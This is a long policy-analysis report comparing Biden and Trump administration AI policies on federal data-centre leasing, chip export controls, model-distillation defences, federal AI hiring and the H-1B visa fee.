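Trump turned part of this into an instruction in June 2026. Section 5(d) of NSPM-11, as published by the White House, directs agencies to prioritise research on "AI reliability, robustness, steerability, and controllability". The memorandum never mentions interpretability, but steerability, as it uses the term, would be hard to achieve reliably without understanding a system's internal behaviour. The research must also serve "mission requirements, including constitutional protections". This gives agencies a reason to study whether an intelligence tool respects privacy,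 but it wouldn't obviously cover other research, such as how chatbots affect the public.

Neither document specifies how much to spend. The Plan also sets no deadline for the DARPA programme, and everything in NSPM-11 depends on funding from Congress. Of the three bodies named for the DARPA programme, CAISI was already short of money and NSF was cutting grants. NSF began terminating grants in large numbers in April 2025, after Trump's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, judged that they focused too heavily on DEI. Government Executive reports that the terminated grants included some on advancing AI and some on deepfake detection, which the Action Plan later supported.

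These terminations were not a decision against safety research, and they don't show whether total spending on it rose or fell. NAIRR gives the field some practical support, since one of its goals is to advance "AI interpretability, security and trust". The administration kept the commitment to this research on paper, and the Action Plan set out a fairly detailed programme, but the evidence that the commitment survived in practice is much weaker.

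### Biden's terms for federal land

In NSM-25, Biden asked his chief of staff's office to coordinate faster permits for AI infrastructure and the clean energy, power lines and fibre-optic cables it needs. The work had to be consistent with the government's climate goals. Six days before leaving office, he went much further in EO 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025).

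That order offered companies federal land for frontier AI data centres. The Energy and Defense departments were each to find at least three sites by 28 February 2025, if possible, then hold a competition and announce the winners by 30 June. Construction was to start by the beginning of 2026, and the data centres were to run at full capacity by the end of 2027. All these dates fell after Biden left office.

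Trump did not revoke Biden's order at first. On 24 January 2025 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, noted in *Biden's Final AI Flurry Raises Important Questions for President Trump to Answer* (2025) that he had not touched any of the AI actions from Biden's last week in office. It thought this understandable because many of them dealt with shared priorities. The Energy Department published a list of 16 possible sites in April, while Biden's order was still in force. On 23 July Trump replaced the order with EO 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025).

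| Subject | EO 14141 (Biden) | EO 14318 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|
| Land | At least three sites each from Energy and Defense | Suitable sites from Energy, Interior and Defense |
| Power | New clean generation to match use hour by hour | No clean energy term; lists gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment |
| Labour | Credit for bidders who plan to pay prevailing wages, hire apprentices and make union agreements | Absent |
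| Security | Lease terms on physical, cyber and supply-chain security, covering model weights | No general lease terms; security considerations on military bases |
| Testing of models | Agreement with AISI on research and evaluations | Absent |
| Small firms | At least one winning bid from smaller firms, if any qualified | Absent |
| Costs | Developers pay, including for environmental reviews | Possible federal loans, grants and tax incentives |
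| Other customers' electricity bills | Credit for plans that avoid raising them | Absent |
| Environmental review | Faster reviews, starting with one general study | More exemptions from review |

The clean energy term was the most demanding. A data centre drawing 1,000 megawatts at midnight would have needed 1,000 megawatts of new clean power at that hour. Its owner could not have met the term by buying solar power generated at noon, unless that power was stored until midnight. Biden's definition of clean energy was fairly broad, and included nuclear power and gas plants that captured and permanently stored at least 90% of their carbon dioxide.

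The testing term was less conspicuous but more unusual. Developers elsewhere could refuse to work with AISI, but anyone who owned or ran a frontier data centre on federal land would have had to sign an agreement with it covering models that anyone developed or ran there. This was probably the nearest Biden came to making government testing compulsory.

Biden told the energy and defence secretaries to require both terms only as far as this was consistent with their legal powers and with national defence, national security or the public interest, so Trump's appointees might have been able to drop terms without a new order.

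The White House fact sheet on the new order, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), says Biden's order would have burdened developers with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". Biden's order did include climate requirements, but the DEI label fits poorly. The selection criteria and lease terms cover wages, small firms and local communities and don't mention race or sex, though one criterion does refer to an earlier Biden order on job quality.

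Trump's policy still covers security, but now mostly by offering companies help. The Action Plan calls for faster permits "while guaranteeing security", and NSPM-11 directs agencies to help willing companies protect their data centres. Individual leases may still contain security terms.

### The sites that went ahead

In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of the 16 sites for private development: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The largest project is at a fifth site, Portsmouth in Ohio. Like Paducah, Portsmouth is a former uranium enrichment plant that the government is still cleaning up.

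The table's Portsmouth entry draws on the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026), and its Paducah entry on the department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The Savannah River entry draws on the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026), and the Oak Ridge entry on Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

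| Site | Progress by August 2026 | Data centre | New power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | Partnership with SoftBank and a local utility announced in March | 10 gigawatts | 10 gigawatts, of which 9.2 gas |
| Paducah | Brookfield, an investment firm, chosen as developer in July | 1.8 gigawatts | 2 gigawatts of gas, plus batteries |
| Savannah River | Amentum, an engineering contractor, chosen in July to negotiate a lease | 1 gigawatt | About 2 gigawatts, first gas and later nuclear |
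| Oak Ridge | Proposals turned down for now | None | None |

The Portsmouth data centre would use as much power as about 7.5 million homes, based on the figure of 750,000 homes per gigawatt in ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). The projects are less advanced than the announcements suggest. Officials and SoftBank's chairman attended a groundbreaking at Portsmouth on 20 March, but Pounds reports that in August the Energy Department was still working to complete and sign the leases there and at Paducah.

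Most of the planned power would not meet Biden's clean-power requirement unless the gas plants captured their carbon. Savannah River might eventually meet it, because his definition of clean power included nuclear. Dropping the conditions has not produced data centres by Biden's dates either. The Energy Department expects construction at Paducah to finish in 2031, four years after his target for full operation. This comparison is a little unfair to Trump, since Biden's dates were only targets and could easily have slipped.

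The condition on electricity bills returned in a different form. Biden had promised that the data centres would impose no new costs on American families (White House, *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership*, 2025). Trump left this out of EO 14318 but later introduced a Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which the Energy Department cites for both Paducah and Savannah River. The developers there plan to build more generating capacity than the data centres need. The department also kept Biden's principle that companies should pay. Its *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* asks for proposals at Oak Ridge that would be "solely funded by the applicants".

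Biden wanted "strong community support" for the data centres. SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) quotes a news report that officials now use federal land partly to overcome growing local opposition. A Kentucky congressman said local and state officials strongly favoured the Paducah project, but the two counties around Oak Ridge have adopted two-year moratoriums on data centres. The moratoriums don't apply to the city of Oak Ridge, and the department's only stated reason for turning down the proposals was that it was concentrating on the other sites.

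### An aim without its conditions

Biden's data centre policy survived if judged by its central mechanism, leasing federal land to AI companies. Trump rewrote and narrowed the policy. He dropped the terms on clean power, labour and model testing, and later brought back the protection for other electricity customers as a pledge.

A fair objection is that those terms were the substance of the policy. Companies were already eager to build data centres, and federal land gave the government something to trade for clean power and access to models. Without the terms, the government gives up the land and gets less in return. The opposite view is that Biden's main purpose, stated in his order, was to have frontier AI built in the United States, and that too many conditions might have driven bidders to private land. The government never held a competition on Biden's terms, so nobody knows whether they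 would have driven bidders away.

The conditions were the part that Trump opposed, and he removed nearly all of them with one sentence revoking the order.

Biden's terms might have lasted longer if he had signed the order a year earlier, because some companies might then have held leases containing them by January 2025. Trump could still have changed the policy for new sites, but he would probably have had to renegotiate the existing leases one by one, with companies that had already started spending money under them.

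## Chip export controls and protection of models from theft

Building computing power at home does less to keep the United States ahead if rivals can buy the same chips or copy the models that run on them. Both administrations therefore limited exports of advanced chips for training and running large models. They also offered to help American developers protect their models and trade secrets from foreign governments and companies.

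The chip controls rest on export law, mainly the Export Control Reform Act, which Trump signed in August 2018, so revoking Biden's EO 14110 did not affect them. They are still a useful comparison because they served NSM-25's aim of keeping a lead in AI and because each president inherited export controls on Chinese technology from the other.

The Act also makes the controls unusually easy to change. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) cites an exemption from the usual proposal, comment period and delay before taking effect, and it took effect the day it appeared. A government can reverse these controls almost as quickly as it can an executive order, although agency rules are normally hard to undo.

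### Biden's chip rules

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring a licence to send certain advanced chips to China. From November 2023, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also required a licence to sell them to a company outside China if its headquarters or ultimate parent was in China. Otherwise a Chinese company could have bought the chips through a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore.

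Five days before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went much further with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). This rule would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exemptions based on a country's tier. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, 18 allies and partners could receive chips without individual licences. Most other countries could receive limited amounts of computing power, while countries under a US arms embargo, including China, got neither exemption. Trusted companies from the United States and some allied countries could obtain a single authorisation to build data centres around the world.

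The same rule covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* calls this the first export control on model weights.

### Reversals under Trump

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the tier rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule and that BIS would not enforce it. Officials said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged diplomatic relations.

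| Date | Decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips going to China | Tighter |
| November 2023 | Licences for Chinese-owned companies abroad | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Worldwide tiers and a control on model weights | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Halt to sales of Nvidia's H20 to China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | No enforcement of the tier rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser |
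| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200 sales | Looser |
| May 2026 | Confirmation that the 2023 rule on Chinese-owned companies still applies | Clearer |
| November 2026 | Limits on remote access and licences for five more countries | Tighter |

BIS did not formally rescind the tier rule for another 18 months, which caused an apparently unintended problem. The tier rule had moved the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned companies to a different part of the regulations (Holland & Knight, 2026). Once BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement still existed. BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026) that it did. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said that "loopholes" may have let the most advanced chips reach companies tied to China's military, according to The Next Web's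 *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

The administration also changed its policy on individual chips. In April 2025 it halted exports of the H20, a processor Nvidia had designed to meet US limits on sales to China, and it reversed that decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

The AI Action Plan, released that same month, treated access to computing power as a matter of national security and called for denying it to adversaries. It proposed location checks to detect chips that had ended up in the wrong country, and new controls on components for chipmaking machines. It also called for American companies to sell allies complete packages of chips, models and software. It did not specify the performance level above which chips could not be sold to China.

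In December 2025, after an October summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds (ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026)). The chips are made in Taiwan, so the government had them pass through the United States to collect its share as a tariff.

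Until then BIS had presumed that it would refuse such a licence. The January 2026 rule replaced that presumption with a case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the H200's level, on several conditions:

- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number of the same product shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The exports could not delay American customers' orders.
- An independent American laboratory had to confirm the chips' performance, which it could do by testing samples.
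- The buyer had to screen the people using the chips remotely.

The US government approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but China's government then restricted imports. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November 2026, while several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the licensed chips to China in the quarter ending on 25 October. On 17 November the company said it was no longer shipping them and did not explain why.

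### The rules in December 2026

By then the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had announced the rule that took effect on 19 November. A scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just drawn attention to chip smuggling. PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) reports that it also stirred debate over whether the government was doing enough to keep chips from China. BIS said in a press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

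The basic licence requirements for China and for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere remain in force. The case-by-case policy for the H200 also appears to remain, since Morrison Foerster do not list its repeal among the November changes.

The new limit on remote access applies when a data centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the regulations' measure of computing speed. The January policy covers chips rated below 21,000 units, so about 570 of the fastest eligible chips would reach the threshold (12,000,000 ÷ 21,000 ≈ 571). That is a small number for training a large model. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

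Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. BIS formally removed most of the tier rule, including the control on model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of the rules on foreign-made chips and an exemption for chip manufacturing.

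In the report's terms, the administration *kept* the 2022 and 2023 controls but *narrowed* them for the H200. It *dropped* the tier rule, then *revived* part of that rule's approach for five countries.

### From watching for spies to working with companies

The effort to protect models changed less abruptly. In section 3.2 of NSM-25, Biden warned that rivals used research partnerships, investments, insiders and hacking to obtain American AI work. The National Security Council and the Director of National Intelligence had until 22 January 2025 to recommend how intelligence agencies could better identify these threats. By April, the director also had to list the critical points in the AI supply chain and the most likely ways foreign actors could disrupt them.

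Biden also told the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks to consider whether a deal would expose training methods, or material such as model weights that would make a powerful system much cheaper to recreate.

Both deadlines fell after Biden left office. The Action Plan then called for defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies, along with CAISI, to help developers guard against hackers and insiders. Trump made this an instruction in section 4(c) of NSPM-11.

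| Subject | NSM-25, section 3.2 | NSPM-11, section 4(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat information | Better intelligence on threats to American AI | Sharing intelligence with willing companies |
| Joint testing | No specific task | Joint red-team exercises |
| Staff | Insider threats named, but no task | Help with vetting |
| Data centres | Protection of AI infrastructure in general | Help with physical and cyber security |
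| Distillation | Not named | Named as an attack to guard against |
| Supply chain | List of weak points | Absent |
| Foreign investment | Review of access to AI secrets | Absent |

The new administration rewrote the policy to say less about studying the threat and more about working with the companies. Biden had promised "appropriate Government assistance" but said little about what that would be. The omissions may make little practical difference, since the investment committee can examine an AI deal under its own statutory powers without being instructed to.

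Trump gave the NSA's AI Security Center a central role in this work. Small Wars Journal (2026) cites an existing arrangement between the NSA and Anthropic in which security-cleared specialists help test and strengthen commercial frontier models. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk only months earlier.

### Distillation

NSPM-11 singles out distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Companies often do this legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors from distilling their models.

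Distillation is hard to stop because it doesn't require breaking into a computer or copying the weights, so the developer has to spot the offenders among its customers. According to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account. A busy ordinary user might reach that too, so volume alone would not necessarily identify a fraudulent account.

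On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a memorandum on foreign campaigns to steal American AI technology. He promised to warn American companies about the campaigns, help them coordinate, develop defences with them and explore ways to hold the culprits accountable (Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*). The day before, a House committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions (Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai described the memorandum as the start of a new round of technology controls "in the name of distillation".

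In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly hid their activity by using resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

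They advise American developers to look for suspicious patterns, share information with one another and subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers. Altering answers could backfire, because a legitimate customer under suspicion would get worse answers without knowing it.

The advisory describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. That may be true, but it is a much stronger claim than saying they used distillation, and some of the details are doubtful. For example, the agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, until late September 2025.

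Alibaba was also one of the ten companies that Washington had approved to buy H200s, which are advanced chips sold by an American company. Later the same year, the government accused Alibaba of extracting American models on an industrial scale.

### Should American companies sell chips to China?

The main argument for selling is that it keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. If they can't buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei or Cambricon, and those companies will earn the money and experience they need to catch up. Castellano argues in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (2026) that the controls may have helped Chinese chipmakers in a way subsidies never could. Huang, whose company had billions of dollars at stake, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200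 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

Opponents want to deny Chinese laboratories computing power while it is scarce. An H200 can train and run advanced models, and the Chinese military could benefit from those models. The January conditions address only part of this objection. A testing laboratory can check that a chip is no faster than the seller claims, but American officials would find it much harder to check what a buyer in China does with it.

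Beijing turned away large numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips because it wanted to rely less on American technology, so it seems unlikely to let Chinese companies become as dependent as the sales' supporters hope. The sales would still earn Nvidia revenue and give Chinese companies some useful chips.

Restricted Nvidia chips have also reached China despite the controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that they draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If that is right, the controls have denied China less than their supporters suggest, though the figure supports enforcing the controls as much as abandoning them.

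The value of chip export controls depends largely on how soon China can make enough good chips itself. If it needs only a year or two, the controls delay Chinese developers only briefly, and American companies lose a large market. If it needs much longer, a shortage could hold back Chinese developers during an important period. In either case, distilling American models lets a Chinese company build a better model with the chips it already has, so chip controls should work better if American developers also protect their models.

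### Why the help lasted and the limits moved

The chip rules changed five times in less than two years under Trump. The change of administration explains why his officials withdrew Biden's tier rule, but not why they stopped H20 sales and then allowed them, or why they loosened the rules in January 2026 and tightened them in November.

Money is probably the biggest reason for the difference. Companies can refuse government help with security, and they lose nothing by accepting it. An export limit can cost a company billions of dollars, which gives it a strong reason to lobby, as Huang did for months before the H200 decision. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled within about two weeks of the November rule, which tightened the controls.

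A president can also offer China chip sales in negotiations. The H200 decision followed a summit with Xi, although diplomacy has not always led to looser rules. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) notes that the November tightening came as Trump prepared to meet Xi again. Improvements in chips add to the pressure to change the rules, because a performance limit that excludes the best chips one year may exclude mediocre ones a few years later.

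Government help for companies protecting their models from theft may look steadier than it was, because most of the evidence is documents. Nobody outside government can tell how much intelligence agencies shared with developers or how many employees they helped vet. If that work slowed in 2025, the public probably would not have noticed, whereas a halt in chip sales shows up in Nvidia's accounts.

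Not all measures to protect models have lasted, either. The control on model weights ended with the tier rule, and Commerce lifted its restriction on Fable 5 in less than three weeks. Both limited what American companies could do with their own products, as the chip rules do, while the measures that continued offered help.

Nvidia may now impose some requirements that would normally come from regulation. At the end of November the company said it would make smaller cloud providers verify who is using its chips and where, a check similar to the one in Biden's unfinished cloud rule. It also said it would support efforts in Congress to limit chip transfers (*Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026)). Limits set by statute would be harder for a president to trade away at a summit.

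## Hiring AI experts into government and admitting them from abroad

A lead in AI depends on people with scarce skills as well as on chips and models. Reports on AI and national security commonly recommend recruiting specialists into government and making it easier for foreign specialists to move to the United States. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel created by Congress, recommended both in 2021, and Biden adopted both in EO 14110 and NSM-25. Under Trump, the government lost technology staff in 2025 and then began recruiting again. Trump also turned against Biden's aim of making skilled immigration easier, and he had not changed course by December 2026.

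Hiring AI experts into government and admitting them from abroad help different employers. Most federal jobs and almost all security clearances are open only to citizens. A foreign researcher who gets a work visa therefore usually joins a company or university, so better government recruitment can't make up for lost immigration.

### Biden's talent surge

In EO 14110, Biden set up a task force to speed up hiring of AI staff, an effort the White House called a "talent surge". GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) checked 13 of the order's early requirements, seven of them about recruitment, and found that agencies had met them all. For example, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) coordinated a pooled hiring action, in which several agencies recruit together, and issued guidance on pay.

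Some of these requirements were easy to meet. One only asked OPM to "consider" a type of appointment that avoids some of the usual hiring procedures. The number of people hired says more:

- By April 2024 agencies had hired over 150 AI experts, according to Federal News Network's *White House looks to add 500 AI experts to federal workforce* (2024). Applications for AI and related jobs had more than doubled compared with the same months in recent years.
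- By July the total was over 200, and the White House expected at least 500 by the end of September 2025 (Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far*).
- By October 2024 it was around 250, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*, an analysis by a legal research institute.

Hiring had slowed from about 25 people a month in the first half of that year to about 17 in the second. At the slower rate, agencies would have hired roughly 430 people by the deadline, so Biden's programme would probably have fallen somewhat short even without a change of administration.

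OPM still had a reason to recruit AI staff after Trump revoked EO 14110, the order that created the task force. OPM (2024) had also linked its work to the AI in Government Act, which Trump signed in December 2020.

### Staff cuts and the Tech Force

In February 2025 agencies began dismissing thousands of probationary employees, who are generally in the first year or two of a job and are easier to fire. The surge's recruits were especially exposed because about 100 of them had joined since the previous April, and most of those were probably still on probation. There seems to be no official count of how many lost their jobs or resigned.

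The government also lost experienced teams. In March 2025 the General Services Administration closed 18F, a group of technologists who built digital services for other agencies. The US Digital Service, which Obama founded, became the US DOGE Service. These changes probably worsened the skills shortage that Brookings later found was slowing agencies' use of AI.

Some older programmes continued. GSA announced a 2026 class of 17 Presidential Innovation Fellows, experienced technologists who join agencies temporarily. The U.S. Digital Corps, which Biden had started for people early in their careers, celebrated its largest graduating class with a speech by Trump's OPM director, Scott Kupor. But those graduates had been recruited earlier, and when LawAI examined the corps, its most recent intake was still the 70 fellows of 2024.

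In December 2025, less than a year after the dismissals began, Kupor launched the US Tech Force. He wanted to recruit 1,000 technologists, potentially by the end of March 2026, to work in agencies for two years. About 40 companies, including Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, were to help train them. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025) compares it with the Obama and Biden programmes, though Kupor stressed that agencies would employ the recruits directly.

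At the end of May 2026, the Tech Force had hired 180 to 200 people, but only ten had started work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). "I'm learning the government hiring process does take time," Kupor said. FedScoop reported that the programme's director expected more than 100 to have started by the end of June and wanted 300 to 500 by the end of the summer.

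| | Biden's talent surge | Trump's Tech Force |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 500 by the end of September 2025 | 1,000, potentially by the end of March 2026 |
| Latest count found | About 250 after 12 months | 180 to 200 after about five months |
| Share of goal | About half | About a fifth |
| Who counts | AI experts | Technologists in general |

The Tech Force hired faster, at nearly 40 people a month compared with 21 under Biden. This overstates the difference, because the Tech Force recruits for a wider range of jobs and almost none of its recruits had started work. Neither figure subtracts people who left. If 100 of Biden's recruits left in 2025, the first 100 members of the Tech Force only replaced them, and the government lost a year of their work.

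Trump has since ordered OPM, in EO 14409, to expand the Tech Force's hiring of cybersecurity specialists by 1 August 2026. This focus on cybersecurity fits an order written largely in response to Mythos, but it is narrower than Biden's effort to recruit AI staff across the government.

### A reserve of outside experts

Trump went further for national security agencies. In section 5 of NSPM-11, he told them to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI specialists faster, but set no target or deadline. He also gave defence and intelligence officials until 3 October 2026 to develop and implement an AI curriculum for existing staff.

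The most unusual idea in that section is an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of people outside government who could help agencies when needed. For example, an agency facing an AI-enabled cyberattack could bring in an engineer from a leading developer for a few weeks instead of trying to match the engineer's salary in a permanent job. OPM had until 3 October to "initiate efforts to establish" the reserve, which is an easy requirement to meet. It is unclear whether the reserve had any members by December.

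A Small Wars Journal article calls the concept "novel and untested" and expects problems with security clearances, intellectual property and private-sector pay. For example, an engineer who spends a month examining a rival company's model for the government can't easily forget what they learned when they return to their own company. "Untested" is fair, but the idea is less novel than the article suggests, since the 2021 commission had proposed a part-time reserve of civilian technologists.

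Federal AI hiring was therefore *revived*. Inertia can't explain this, because officials had to build a new programme after helping to dismantle the old ones. Still, any government that wants to use more AI needs people who understand it, so the revival is better evidence that the government needs AI experts than that hiring drives are a good way to recruit them. Both drives were slow. Recruits may also hesitate to leave a company for a government that recently dismissed so many new employees and lost a director of CAISI after four days.

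### Foreign experts as a national security priority

In section 3.1 of NSM-25, his strongest statement on skilled immigration, Biden declared that helping noncitizens "highly skilled in AI and related fields" to enter and work in the country legally "constitutes a national security priority". He reasoned that immigrant scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs had built much of the American AI industry, and that the country had to train its own specialists as well as attract foreign ones.

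Biden told the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to use every available legal power to bring such people in quickly, after appropriate vetting. The national security adviser had until 22 January 2025 to convene agencies to look for ways to speed up visas for people who work with sensitive technologies, such as narrowing the criteria that trigger an extra security review. Biden's economists had until 22 April to analyse the market for AI talent at home and abroad.

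Both dates fell after Biden left office. He also could not raise visa limits, which Congress sets, so the memorandum would have had limited effect even under a successor willing to carry it out.

Trump's advisers left immigration out of the AI Action Plan despite many requests to include it, and NSPM-11 doesn't mention admitting foreign experts either. The report classes the policy as *dropped*, which understates the change because, between the two documents, Trump made one of the main immigration routes for skilled workers much more expensive.

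### The $100,000 fee and the case for it

The H-1B visa lets employers bring in foreign workers temporarily for specialised jobs, including many in software and research. The White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025), a proclamation Trump signed on 19 September 2025, required employers to pay $100,000 for a new H-1B petition. It applied mainly to workers who were still abroad, and the government could make exceptions in the national interest.

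Trump argued that employers had deliberately exploited the programme to replace Americans with "lower-paid, lower-skilled labor". He said this had held down wages and made it harder to attract the most skilled foreigners, damaging both the economy and national security. In the proclamation, he blamed IT outsourcing firms in particular, according to a summary by NAFSA, an association for international education. He also told agencies to start writing rules that would raise the minimum pay for foreign workers and favour the most skilled and best-paid applicants.

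A flat fee does push in that direction. An H-1B visa normally lasts three years initially, so the fee costs an employer about $33,000 a year. That adds about 42% to the cost of employing a programmer on an $80,000 salary, which would wipe out most of the savings from hiring abroad, but less than 7% for an AI researcher on $500,000. On this view, the fee would deter the abuses, and the leading AI companies could still hire whoever they wanted.

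Current pay is a poor guide to a young researcher's value, which weakens this argument. A university laboratory or a small startup might not be able to find $100,000 for a new PhD graduate, even one who would have gone on to do important work. Stuart Anderson, a critic writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees the administration's measures simply as restrictions on hiring skilled foreigners (*Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, 2026).

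Trump had still not rescinded NSM-25 when he signed the proclamation. For more than eight months, Biden's statement that admitting skilled AI workers was a national security priority remained official policy, but only on paper, while the proclamation called the main visa programme for skilled workers a threat to national security.

### The fee in court

Judges have disagreed about whether a president can impose such a fee. In December 2025 Judge Beryl Howell in Washington ruled that Trump could, rejecting a challenge from the US Chamber of Commerce (Fortune (2025)). The Supreme Court struck down his global tariffs in February 2026.

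Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts ruled against the $100,000 H-1B fee on 8 June in a case brought by 20 states, relying partly on the tariff decision (Sorokin (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*). Bloomberg Government's *Congress’ Taxing Power Key to Trump Loss on $100,000 H-1B Fee* explains that the central issue was Congress's power to tax. A president may have wide powers to restrict entry to the country without having the power to charge for it.

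The government got the ruling paused four days later. On 24 July a federal appeals court refused to keep the fee in place during the appeal (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). After that, the immigration service could not charge it, according to the University of Michigan International Center's *$100,000 H-1B Fee Invalidated* (2026). A California judge has also thrown out the agencies' policies for collecting the fee because the agencies skipped required rulemaking steps (Law360, *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*).

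In September 2026 Trump extended the H-1B fee to 21 September 2027 and ordered closer scrutiny of companies that hire foreign workers, especially those accused of laying off Americans (The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026)).

A month earlier, the Department of Homeland Security had proposed a fee that would have much the same effect. *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual limit on H-1B visas. The department relies on a statute that lets it set fees, and justifies the charge as a way to recover part of the cost of the immigration system rather than as a restriction on entry. That may answer the objection about taxes, though a court could still ask why H-1B employers should pay so much of other people's costs. The new fee would be added to any others, so if the government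 also won its appeal, some employers would owe $203,265 for one worker.

There was no sign of a final rule by early December. If the department finishes one, the next president will find it harder to undo than a proclamation.

### What the fee did to AI hiring

Bloomberg Government reports that the fee effectively blocked H-1B hiring at hospitals, universities and schools, and contributed to a steep drop in entries for the spring 2026 visa lottery. No published figures seem to separate AI workers from other applicants. The lottery covers many occupations, so the drop could mean fewer AI researchers, fewer outsourced programmers, or both.

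Within AI, the fee probably hurt mainly universities. Large developers could afford it, and because it was aimed at people abroad, they could often avoid it by hiring foreign graduates of American universities who were already in the country.

The proposed rule would shift the cost to companies, which would have to pay for foreign graduates already in the United States, including many of the young researchers whom AI developers and startups want to hire. Universities would not pay because they are exempt from the annual limit.

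### Why the immigration policy was dropped

Biden's plan to attract foreign AI experts conflicted with Trump's broader promise to put American workers first, which mattered more to Trump than the wishes of AI companies. His officials did not argue that foreign experts were useless or that the plan had failed, and agencies had hardly had time to carry it out. Federal recruitment of AI experts did not conflict with the promise, since those jobs go mostly to Americans.

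An administration that wanted to restrict skilled immigration in general would have abandoned this policy whether or not it helped American AI. Its abandonment is therefore strong evidence that it was not politically durable, but very weak evidence about whether it would have worked.

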